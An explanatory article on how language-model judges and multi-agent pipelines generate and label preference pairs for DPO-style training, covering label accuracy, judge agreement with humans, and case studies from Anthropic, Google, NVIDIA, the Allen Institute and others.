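# The quality of preference data generated and judged by language models without human checks

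## Preference pairs, model judges and what counts as quality

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Further training then shapes how the model answers people, and much of that training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one labeled "rejected". At first people supplied the labels, but language models now supply many of them and often write the answers too.

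A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) includes two answers to a user who asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The first recommends an app for the purpose. The second declines, explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and warns of legal trouble. The paper uses them to show how a model can revise its own first draft, but they would also form a preference pair if the refusal were marked chosen and the app recommendation rejected.

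### How a pair trains a model

One method uses preference pairs to train a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers numerically. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula in which the probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which pushes chosen answers above rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

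Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They kept the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, and showed that the model which best meets it already contains the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward equals a constant β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes that answer than the starting model did. The extra term cancels when both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

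$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w)-\log R(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad R(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training writes a given answer, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratio R(y) measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The loss takes the logarithm of this ratio for the chosen answer, subtracts the logarithm for the rejected one, and multiplies the difference by β to get a margin in favour of the chosen answer. With a large β, a small shift in probabilities is enough to make the loss small, so the model stays near its starting point. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts common values of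 β between 0.03 and 0.1. The logistic function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The outer logarithm and the minus sign make the loss small when that number is close to 1, and 𝔼 averages over the dataset 𝒟.

Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss for the wifi pair is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the app. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. If the labels were swapped, the same change would raise the loss to 0.76, and training would favour the app instead. The formula doesn't test whether the label is right. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the more the model's implicit rewards contradict a pair's label, the more strongly that pair affects the model's update. This helps when the label is correct, but it gives a wrong label more influence on pairs that the model already had in the right order.

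### How model labels replaced human ones

A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scoring, for instance on a scale of 1 to 10, from pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers and may be allowed to declare a tie. A pipeline can also turn scores into preference labels by marking the higher-scoring answer as chosen.

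Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced such labels for harmlessness in 2022. They wrote 16 short principles, one of which was to choose the less harmful answer. For each pair, the judge received a randomly drawn principle and picked option A or B, and its probabilities for the two letters became the label. The judge labelled 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, while 135,296 helpfulness comparisons kept their human labels. Crowdworkers then found the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels' source, because the older human labels probably rewarded evasive refusals, and the crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer refusals that give reasons.

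A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran a cleaner experiment. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback versus human feedback), they trained one set of models on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 model, then asked people to compare the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the model-labelled version to a baseline trained on neither set of labels 71% of the time, and the human-labelled version 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on model labels, against 76% after training on human ones. This is good evidence that model labels can substitute for human ones on short, familiar tasks. However, human judgments still influenced the model's labels,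 because the researchers chose its prompt by testing candidates against human preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the use of model judges as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. It then matters how close the two probabilities are and what training does with the difference. Model judges have since spread to evaluation, as a textbook with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), recounts. The same kind of judge can therefore label the training data and grade the model trained on it.

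### Four meanings of quality

"High-quality preference data" may mean that the labels are right, that they are repeatable, that the chosen answers are good in themselves, or that the prompts cover what matters. A dataset can easily have some of these properties and lack others.

Repeatability is the easiest to measure, since it takes only the same judge and the same pairs. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, sampled 32 verdicts on every pair. On average, 91.9% of the verdicts matched the pair's majority on helpfulness and 88.1% on summarization. They add that self-consistency does not imply that a judge reflects human preferences. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the extreme example of a judge that always picks the answer in position A, which would repeat itself perfectly while ignoring the answers. Two of the judges they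 tested came close to this, with reliability above 0.95 and a strong bias towards one position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) draws the same distinction with two small open models and human ratings.

Repeated votes correct only errors that vary from call to call. If a judge were right on 75% of calls and its mistakes were independent, a majority of 11 votes would be right about 97% of the time. If it made the same mistake on every call, more votes would not help. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to recover the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, but that verdict is only the answer the judge gives most often. Averaging can even make a judge less accurate. When Lee and colleagues averaged a judge's preferences over several sampled rationales, its agreement with people fell.

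A correct label identifies the better of two answers, but both may be poor. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a toy case in which "better" meant having more bold section headings. Their model wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. They gave it pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, so every label was correct but every chosen answer was below the model's own level. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers reduced the count to 4.4. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, and it added far more than any answer in the data contained.

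Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the chosen answer matters. Pan and colleagues improved the chosen answer while keeping the quality gap between the two answers roughly constant, which added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark whose standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Widening the gap with the chosen answers fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Geng and colleagues concluded that the gap matters most, as long as the chosen answer is not much worse than what the model already writes. Both groups started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but measured success differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, many with fixed correct answers, and such benchmarks also moved much less than AlpacaEval 2 in Pan's experiments. Pan and colleagues rated quality with a reward model, so an "improved" answer in their experiments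 is one that the reward model scored higher.

Coverage is a property of the whole collection, and no inspection of single pairs will reveal a lack of it. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared five open datasets. In the four general ones, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning came to only 2% to 6% each. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, shows the cost of a narrow set. A separate reward model confirmed its labels more consistently than those of the other four, yet it contains nothing but programming. Training on it raised one Llama model from 57.9 to 70.7 on the coding test HumanEval and lowered it from 55.0 to 45.1 on ARC-Challenge, a test of reasoning. UltraFeedback, a popular set with scores from GPT-4, has the opposite profile: broad, with more than three quarters of its prompts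 rated good or excellent by a judge, but with only 70–80% of its labels confirmed. (A failure to confirm means that two models disagree. Either could be wrong.)

Pan and colleagues extend the idea of coverage to answers. In their theorem, DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer could never appear in the data. Real networks share their weights across all answers, so training can still change that probability, as the runaway headings show. The warning still applies to kinds of answer that the preferences in the pairs don't push the model towards.

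### Agreement, chance and the human reference

To call a label right one needs a reference. For mathematics or code it can be a known correct answer or a passing test. For most open-ended prompts it is a human verdict, and the usual measure is the share of pairs on which judge and person agree. Raw agreement flatters, since two raters who guess will also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

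$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each prefers the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the raters are 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If both had preferred the first answer on 80% of pairs, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.375.

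Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a common test of judges, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, but this comparison overstates the drop a little. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa presumably includes them. If two labels were used equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

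Human judgments are an unreliable reference too. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% for helpfulness (kappa 0.58) and 60% for summarization (kappa 0.21). On summarization, the model judge agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. With only 50 items, the standard error at 60% is about seven percentage points, but larger samples also show inconsistent human judgments. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found clear disagreement among annotators on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, after setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators also contradict themselves, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart,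 on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated.

Annotators sometimes disagree out of carelessness, but some disagreement is not error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and differences in values. In those cases, a majority vote records the more common view among the annotators, and a judge that sides with the minority is marked wrong. The highest accuracy a judge can reach against human labels is therefore below 100%, and it depends on the task and on who did the labelling.

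### Where a person could step in

People can take part in a pipeline by writing or vetting the prompts, reading the answers, reviewing the labels, calibrating the judge against human verdicts, or evaluating the trained model. Strictly speaking, a pipeline runs without human checks only if nobody doing any of these things can change the outcome. Published pipelines rarely meet that definition, and "no human labels" usually describes only one of the five activities.

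| Point | Bai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | People wrote all helpfulness prompts and just under a quarter of the harmlessness prompts | Reddit posts and people's side of dialogues | Model-written |
| Answers | No human check | From existing datasets with human ratings | Automatic filters only |
| Labels | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | A model | A model, by majority of 32 votes |
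| Calibration of the judge | 438 test comparisons, written and ranked by researchers | Human labels on 3,000–4,000 examples per task | None reported for the labelling judge |
| Evaluation of the trained model | Crowdworkers | Human evaluators | A second judge, with a human check on 50 comparisons per task |

The last column comes closest to the strict sense. The human check there covered gpt-oss-20b, the judge that graded the finished models. A different model, Qwen-3-32B, produced the training labels, so the check did not directly measure their accuracy. Geng and colleagues used no judge at all in their main recipe. They marked an answer from a 3-billion-parameter model as chosen and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as rejected, without any person or model reading either.

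## How a multi-agent pipeline builds a preference dataset

A multi-agent pipeline divides the work of making preference pairs among several model calls. One call writes an answer, another criticises it, and a third decides which version is best. Arif, Farid and colleagues built such a pipeline and published its prompts and most of its test results in *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (2024), which they presented at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025. They first looked for a model that could replace human annotators as the judge, then used that judge to find the best way of writing answers, so any fault in the judge affects every later step.

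### Choosing the judge

The candidate judges were two sizes of Meta's Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), two of Google's Gemma-2 (9 and 27 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All six date from 2024, and stronger judges are now available. Each model judged answers from Alpaca-Eval, a collection with human verdicts, in three prompt formats. In direct comparison, the judge saw both answers and picked A, B or a tie. In independent scoring, it scored each answer in a separate conversation. In combined scoring, it saw both answers together and scored each out of 5, 10 or 100.

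| Prompt format | Kappa of GPT-4o | Mean kappa of all six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.372 | 0.29 |
| Independent scoring, out of 10 | 0.249 | 0.21 |
| Combined scoring, out of 5 | 0.393 | 0.31 |
| Combined scoring, out of 10 | 0.382 | 0.31 |
| Combined scoring, out of 100 | 0.401 | 0.30 |

Independent scoring did worst with every judge. Arif and colleagues suggest that a judge seeing one answer at a time has to recalibrate its scale for each. That is plausible, but their prompt also mistakenly told the judge to begin by "comparing the two responses" when there was only one, which may account for part of the deficit. They chose combined scoring out of 10. The three scales gave such similar results that another choice would probably have changed nothing.

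Arif and colleagues next compared single judges with panels, whose members vote, and with debates. They used three more test sets with human verdicts, Fair-Eval, PandaLM-Eval and MT-Bench. In a debate, one model plays a psychologist, a member of the general public and a critic, who discuss the two answers before each gives final scores.

| Set-up | Fair-Eval | PandaLM-Eval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
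| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best other single judge | 0.389 (Gemma-2-27B) | 0.613 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.388 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Best panel | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| Best debate (GPT-4o in all roles) | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

Arif and colleagues tested every combination of two to six models, 57 panels in all, and a different panel scored highest on each test set. The best panel on Fair-Eval combined both Gemmas, the small Llama and GPT-4o-mini, but it scored 0.604 and 0.395 on the other two sets, lower than GPT-4o alone. The best panel on MT-Bench, GPT-4o with the large Llama, scored only 0.273 on Fair-Eval. Fair-Eval has just 80 items, so a kappa near 0.4 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and the highest of 57 scores on the same items will usually be partly due to luck. Models that share many of their mistakes gain little from voting, and on PandaLM-Eval and MT-Bench the best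 panel was within 0.02 of GPT-4o alone.

Debate raised GPT-4o's kappa on Fair-Eval and lowered it on the other two sets. It also cut the small Llama's kappa on Fair-Eval from 0.206 to 0.080. The role prompts, which Arif and colleagues based on an earlier study of debate, may partly explain the drops. One prompt describes a member of the public who is "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation", and another has a critic check for good wording "in summary writing". Neither role suits ordinary questions, so this is a weak test of what debate could do.

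Fair-Eval compares answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna-13B, an open model. GPT-4o leaned towards Vicuna, although Arif and colleagues had expected that a GPT judge might favour the GPT answers. Its agreement with people was 0.92 where they had preferred Vicuna and 0.59 where they had preferred GPT-3.5. Arif and colleagues point out that Vicuna learned from conversations with GPT models, so its answers may resemble theirs. This doesn't explain why the small Llama leaned even further towards Vicuna, at 0.92 and 0.41. Gemma-2-27B was almost even, at 0.80 and 0.78.

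The researchers chose GPT-4o as the only judge. It was more consistent across test sets than the panels and debates, it cost less to run, and it would not be judging its own answers, because Llama and Gemma would write the responses. These reasons are sensible, but GPT-4o's kappa on MT-Bench was 0.410, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and it made every later decision in the pipeline.

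### Three drafts and one verdict

The writing stage is a loop between a writer model and a reviewer model. The writer drafts an answer. The reviewer receives the question and the draft, comments on points such as accuracy and helpfulness, scores the draft out of 10, and suggests improvements. The writer then receives the suggestions with an instruction to update its answer and leave out any thanks or preamble. Arif and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in both roles on 500 prompts from Capybara, an open preference dataset. GPT-4o compared the loop's answers with answers that GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma had each written without review.

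| Writer | Reviewer | Win rate against GPT-4o | Against Llama alone | Against Gemma alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 39.2% | – | 33.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 47.8% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama | Gemma | 49.0% | 71.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama | Both | 48.6% | 68.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemma | None | 38.6% | 66.6% | – |
| Gemma | Gemma | 41.4% | 64.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemma | Llama | 41.2% | 61.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemma | Both | 42.0% | 67.6% | 52.4% |

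Llama as writer with Gemma as reviewer came first in every column of the results table, and Arif and colleagues conclude that the two models have complementary strengths. The table suggests that most of the improvement came from revision itself. When Llama reviewed its own drafts, its win rate against GPT-4o rose from 39.2% to 47.8%. Replacing Llama with Gemma as reviewer added another 1.2 points, which is within the noise for 500 prompts. The same change added more against unreviewed answers, with gains of 6.0 points against Llama's and 8.2 against Gemma's. Gemma as writer gained little from any reviewer. When Llama reviewed Gemma's drafts, the revised answers lost to the unrevised ones slightly more often than they won.

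The win rates are also inconsistent as measurements of a single quality. GPT-4o preferred Gemma alone to Llama alone on 66.6% of prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a system that beats Llama 71.8% of the time should then beat Gemma about 56% of the time, but the recorded figure is 73.8%. The order of the answers could have caused this discrepancy. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore order, but Arif and colleagues describe no second run with the answers swapped. Answer length could also have caused it, since revision may make answers longer and model judges tend to prefer longer ones, but the study doesn't report lengths.

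For the final datasets, Llama wrote and Gemma reviewed over three rounds, producing three drafts per prompt. GPT-4o marked the best draft as accepted and the other two as rejected. Each prompt can therefore supply two preference pairs that share the accepted draft. Arif and colleagues also released the data in a format for Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from answers individually marked good or bad instead of from pairs. A rejected draft in a pair is only worse than the accepted one, but KTO treats it as bad, so two thirds of the drafts count as bad even where all three were fine.

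Arif and colleagues trained no model on these datasets, so the study doesn't show that the data improves one. They list that experiment as future work. They also report no human check of the finished pairs. Human judgments entered only at the calibration stage, through the verdicts in the four test sets. GPT-4o judged both the comparisons behind the win rates and the training data. The win rates therefore show only that the loop produces answers GPT-4o rates highly. They don't show whether people would like those answers, or whether a model would learn anything useful from the difference between the drafts.

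### Pairs made from successive drafts

GPT-4o's test results as a judge may not carry over to the final step of the pipeline. Arif and colleagues tested it on answers from different systems, such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and such answers often differ in content and style. In the pipeline, it ranked a small model's first draft and two successive revisions by the same model, which probably share their structure and many of their sentences.

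Judges do worse when two answers are hard to tell apart. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives accuracy figures for the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o on RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 96.6% of ordinary chat pairs but only 70.4% of "Chat-Hard" pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The Chat-Hard pairs are not successive drafts, so the 70.4% figure is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy on the Fellowship data. It does suggest that the pipeline used GPT-4o for the kind of comparison it judges least accurately.

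The similarity of two answers also affects what a model learns from them. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive word or word fragment. If two drafts open with the same passage, that passage adds the same amount to log R(y_w) and log R(y_l), so it cancels in the DPO loss. Training acts only on the text from the first difference onward. If the final draft only corrects a wrong date and the judge labels the pair correctly, the model learns that correction and little else, which is ideal. If the drafts differ only in a synonym, the model learns to prefer the word in whichever draft the judge arbitrarily chose.

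Researchers disagree about whether pairs of similar answers are useful. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removes any pair whose two texts score 0.90 or more for similarity, where 1 means identical, on the grounds that such pairs carry no meaningful preference signal. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, welcome the "quite subtle" differences in their pairs because similar answers are harder for the model in training to tell apart. Liquid AI makes close pairs on purpose. For instruction-following prompts, another model revises the chosen answer to improve it further, according to the company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The disagreement is probably about how much one can trust the label. If the revision fixes a known defect, a close pair trains the model on that specific correction. In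 the Fellowship pipeline, no one checked that a revision had fixed anything.

Arif and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o accepted each draft, which would have helped in interpreting its labels. If it nearly always accepted the last draft, the labels would add almost nothing to the rule "later is better", and a model trained on them could learn to favor whatever marks a text as revised. If it accepted each draft about a third of the time, either the reviews did not improve the drafts or GPT-4o could not detect the improvement.

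### Sending weak pairs back

The Fellowship pipeline keeps every prompt's drafts, however little they differ in quality. Zhou and colleagues added a step that can reject a pair. In their text experiments, the model in training writes five answers to a prompt. GPT-4o scores them with the help of a web search and a small open reward model, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. A separate GPT-4o call then rates the pair as a whole. If the rating falls below a threshold, the system rewrites both the writer's prompt and the judge's instructions and starts again. Zhou and colleagues write this step as gradient ascent, but the gradient is an analogy, since only the wording of the prompts changes. No model's weights change until DPO begins.

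Unlike Arif and colleagues, they trained models on the result and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With GPT-4o as a plain judge, the average score on their language benchmarks was 56.9. The outside tools raised it to 59.9, and the feedback loop to 61.0. Some of these benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so the gain does not depend entirely on a model's judgment. The loop contributed more in other fields, raising average scores from 25.2 to 30.6 in medical image analysis and from 30.5 to 40.5 in robot control. In the medical case, however, the chosen answers were existing reference answers and the model in training supplied only the rejected ones, so that result is weak evidence of whether a pipeline can write good chosen answers by itself.

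On 200 hand-picked examples about images, human reviewers found the judge 67.2% accurate without tools and feedback and 89.6% accurate with both. People also rated 800 finished examples, and Zhou and colleagues report that the raters were generally satisfied. Neither review changed the data, so they were not human checks in the strict sense. The pair-rating step also has a weakness, because GPT-4o both ranks the answers and approves the pair. If it mistakes a fluent error for a good answer in the first call, it may well do so again in the second.

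### Replacing the judge with a reward model

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes a change to the labelling step. Several versions of the model, taken from different points in its development, answered each prompt. For prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or instructions about format, NVIDIA used the known solution or a program to determine which answer was right. For the rest, it at first used a language model prompted to act as a judge. NVIDIA ran the judge on each pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed. This removes pairs whose verdict depends on the order, but not pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders.

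NVIDIA later switched to a reward model it had trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled examples. The model rates an answer on five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and their weighted sum gives the overall score. On Chat-Hard, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted judge 54%, which is barely better than guessing. Other model judges did better on the same pairs, with GPT-4o reaching 70% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 81%. On ordinary chat pairs, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of the reward model.

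A reward model also measures how much better one answer is. DPO ignores this. It keeps widening the margin between chosen and rejected answers, even if the rejected one is nearly as good, and NVIDIA found that the model then "unlearned" good answers that happened to be on the losing side. Its alternative, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), sets a target for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

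Here a is the margin from the DPO loss, and b is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The loss is zero when a equals b. If the chosen answer leads by 0.2, σ(b) is 0.55, and training stops once the model's own margin implies a 55% preference. If it leads by 3, the target is 95%. DPO would push towards 100% in both cases. This looks like a natural remedy for pairs of successive drafts, provided the reward model can score small differences correctly.

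After NVIDIA's DPO stage, the model followed all instructions on 61.7% of prompts in IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. One round of RPO raised this to 78.2%. The new loss may not be the only cause of the gain, since NVIDIA also increased the number of pairs from 160,000 to 300,000 and relaxed its filter on the chosen answers.

Models produced more than 98% of the data for these training stages. Humans contributed about 20,000 examples, half of them the HelpSteer2 labels used to train the reward model. Through that model, human preferences still shaped hundreds of thousands of labels generated by models.

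### Many writers and one scorer: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used a different method to create contrast between answers. Its *Tulu 3* (2024) adapts the recipe behind UltraFeedback. Four models drawn at random from a pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and an answer picked at random from those with lower averages becomes the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 such pairs. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000, or less than four cents a pair.

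To test how much the choice of judge matters, the institute had five judges rate the same answers to 10,000 prompts and then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The range is probably narrow because four different models often give answers of clearly different quality, which any competent judge can rank. The finding may not hold when the judge ranks three drafts by one writer.

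The institute also tested whether the chosen answers followed instructions. It generated more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained instructions that a program could check, then ran the program on the chosen answers. About 26,000 passed, so roughly 60% of the answers that GPT-4o had rated highest of four broke at least one explicit instruction. The labels could still be right, since they only rank the answers and the rejected ones may have been worse. The institute still used the unchecked version. Training on the subset that passed raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks.

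A year later, the institute tried to update the recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025). It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and brought in stronger models as writers. The average score over nine benchmarks barely changed, from 55.5 with the older preference data to 55.4 with the new data. But the score on AlpacaEval 2, which a GPT-4 model judges, rose from 35.2 to 47.5, while IFEval fell from 84.5 to 80.8 and the reasoning test BBH from 55.6 to 51.2.

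The institute thinks the models writing the answers had become too good. If all four answers are strong, the chosen and rejected ones hardly differ. It therefore made the rejected answers worse on purpose. Including answers from weak models for every prompt raised the average to 56.3, and rejecting the lowest-scoring answer instead of a random loser raised it to 57.4. Before the contrast was restored, a better judge and better writing models had brought no overall gain. This is a concern for pipelines that refine several drafts of one answer, because refinement reduces that contrast.

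The final Olmo 3 mix combines these pairs with others that follow the rule of Geng and colleagues, which labels answers by model size. Training on both gave a score of 60.4, against 57.6 for the size-based pairs alone, although about two thirds of that gain came from BBH. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs from one fixed large and one fixed small model consistently did worse than judged pairs from many models.

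In both kinds of pair, the chosen answer tended to be longer. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, it was at least 538 tokens (words or word fragments) longer than the rejected one. The institute limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, but staff who tried out the models by hand almost always preferred the more concise one. These "vibe tests" are a human check on the trained model. They also helped decide which version went on to the next stage, and took precedence over the benchmark average.

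### What model reports from 2026 disclose

In recent reports, developers get model labels in two common ways. Some prompt a general-purpose model to score answers, as Arif and colleagues did, and others train a reward model for the job. The reports usually explain how developers formed the pairs but give less detail about where the judge's standards came from.

The Japanese research group LLM-jp takes the first approach. According to its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b scores the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair if the gap between them is large enough. A further filter removes pairs with very unequal lengths. The same model had already written most of the answers for the previous training stage and kept only those to which it gave full marks on five criteria. Because one model fills all these roles, errors it misses can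 pass through every stage. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* describes a larger pipeline that also pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, but with a panel of models as judge. The finished set has about 700,000 conversations. When scores are tied, Liquid AI prefers answers from the model being trained to those from elsewhere.

In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI replaces the fixed dataset with answers generated during training. The current model writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. Training weights each answer by that probability, so a near tie has little effect, much as in RPO. An answer that loops endlessly loses automatically. Mistral found that this method matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. However, it leaves no finished dataset for outsiders to inspect. Mistral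 describes the reward model's training material only as "structured pairwise data", without specifying whether people or models supplied the labels.

NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, along with votes by users of a public site that compares chatbots and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which means 28 comparisons for eight answers. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs, of which about 50,000 came from the two HelpSteer sets. It built some of the others by having a strong model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, then pairing that polished but misdirected answer, as the rejected one, with a good answer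 from a weaker model. A reward model can't get these pairs right by rewarding polish, as it could if the stronger model always wrote the preferred answer.

Model-written answers can also be better training material than human-written ones. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of refusals to unsafe requests for training a small language model. People wrote one set. For the other, the developers instructed the model itself to refuse and used its refusal as the chosen answer. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so the developers used them for a collection of more than 100,000 pairs.

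## How often a judge's label matches a person's

In most of these pipelines, a judge or a reward model chooses between two answers. The usual measure of how well it chooses is label accuracy, the share of its labels that match a reference. The same judge can score quite differently depending on whether the reference is one person's choice, a majority vote or a known correct answer.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer on 90% of pairs, a careful person picks it on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (72% of pairs) or both are wrong (2%), so the judge's measured accuracy against that person is 74%. A majority of three such people is right on about 90% of pairs, and against that majority the judge scores 82%. Both figures are below the judge's true 90%, which could be measured only against known correct answers. If the judge and the people tend to make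 the same mistakes, for instance because both like long answers, the measured figure can be too high.

Most datasets have a single human annotation per item, according to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), so a judge's label is often compared with only one person's. Merging several people's ratings into one label can also mislead when they disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that, in such cases, the judge that best matches the merged labels can perform up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for the disagreement.

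### Open-ended answers

The best-known figure comes from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, in which strong judges reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MT-Bench pairs, and each matched the human label on 79.5% of them. They scored strictly, showing each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as errors.

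Other collections of human preferences give lower figures. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark that includes a large and varied set of human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o matched people's choices in that set 67.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Inconsistent human choices explain some of the shortfall but probably not all of it, because an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs reached 77.3%.

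Newer judges don't always agree closely with people either. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a small model's answers to students' policy questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge saw three graded examples and the passages the small model had retrieved. Its kappa with human raters was 0.40 on whether answers stuck to the passages and only 0.14 on whether they were correct. It also gave higher correctness scores, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24. One possible reason is that the retrieved passages didn't always contain the rule that answered the question.

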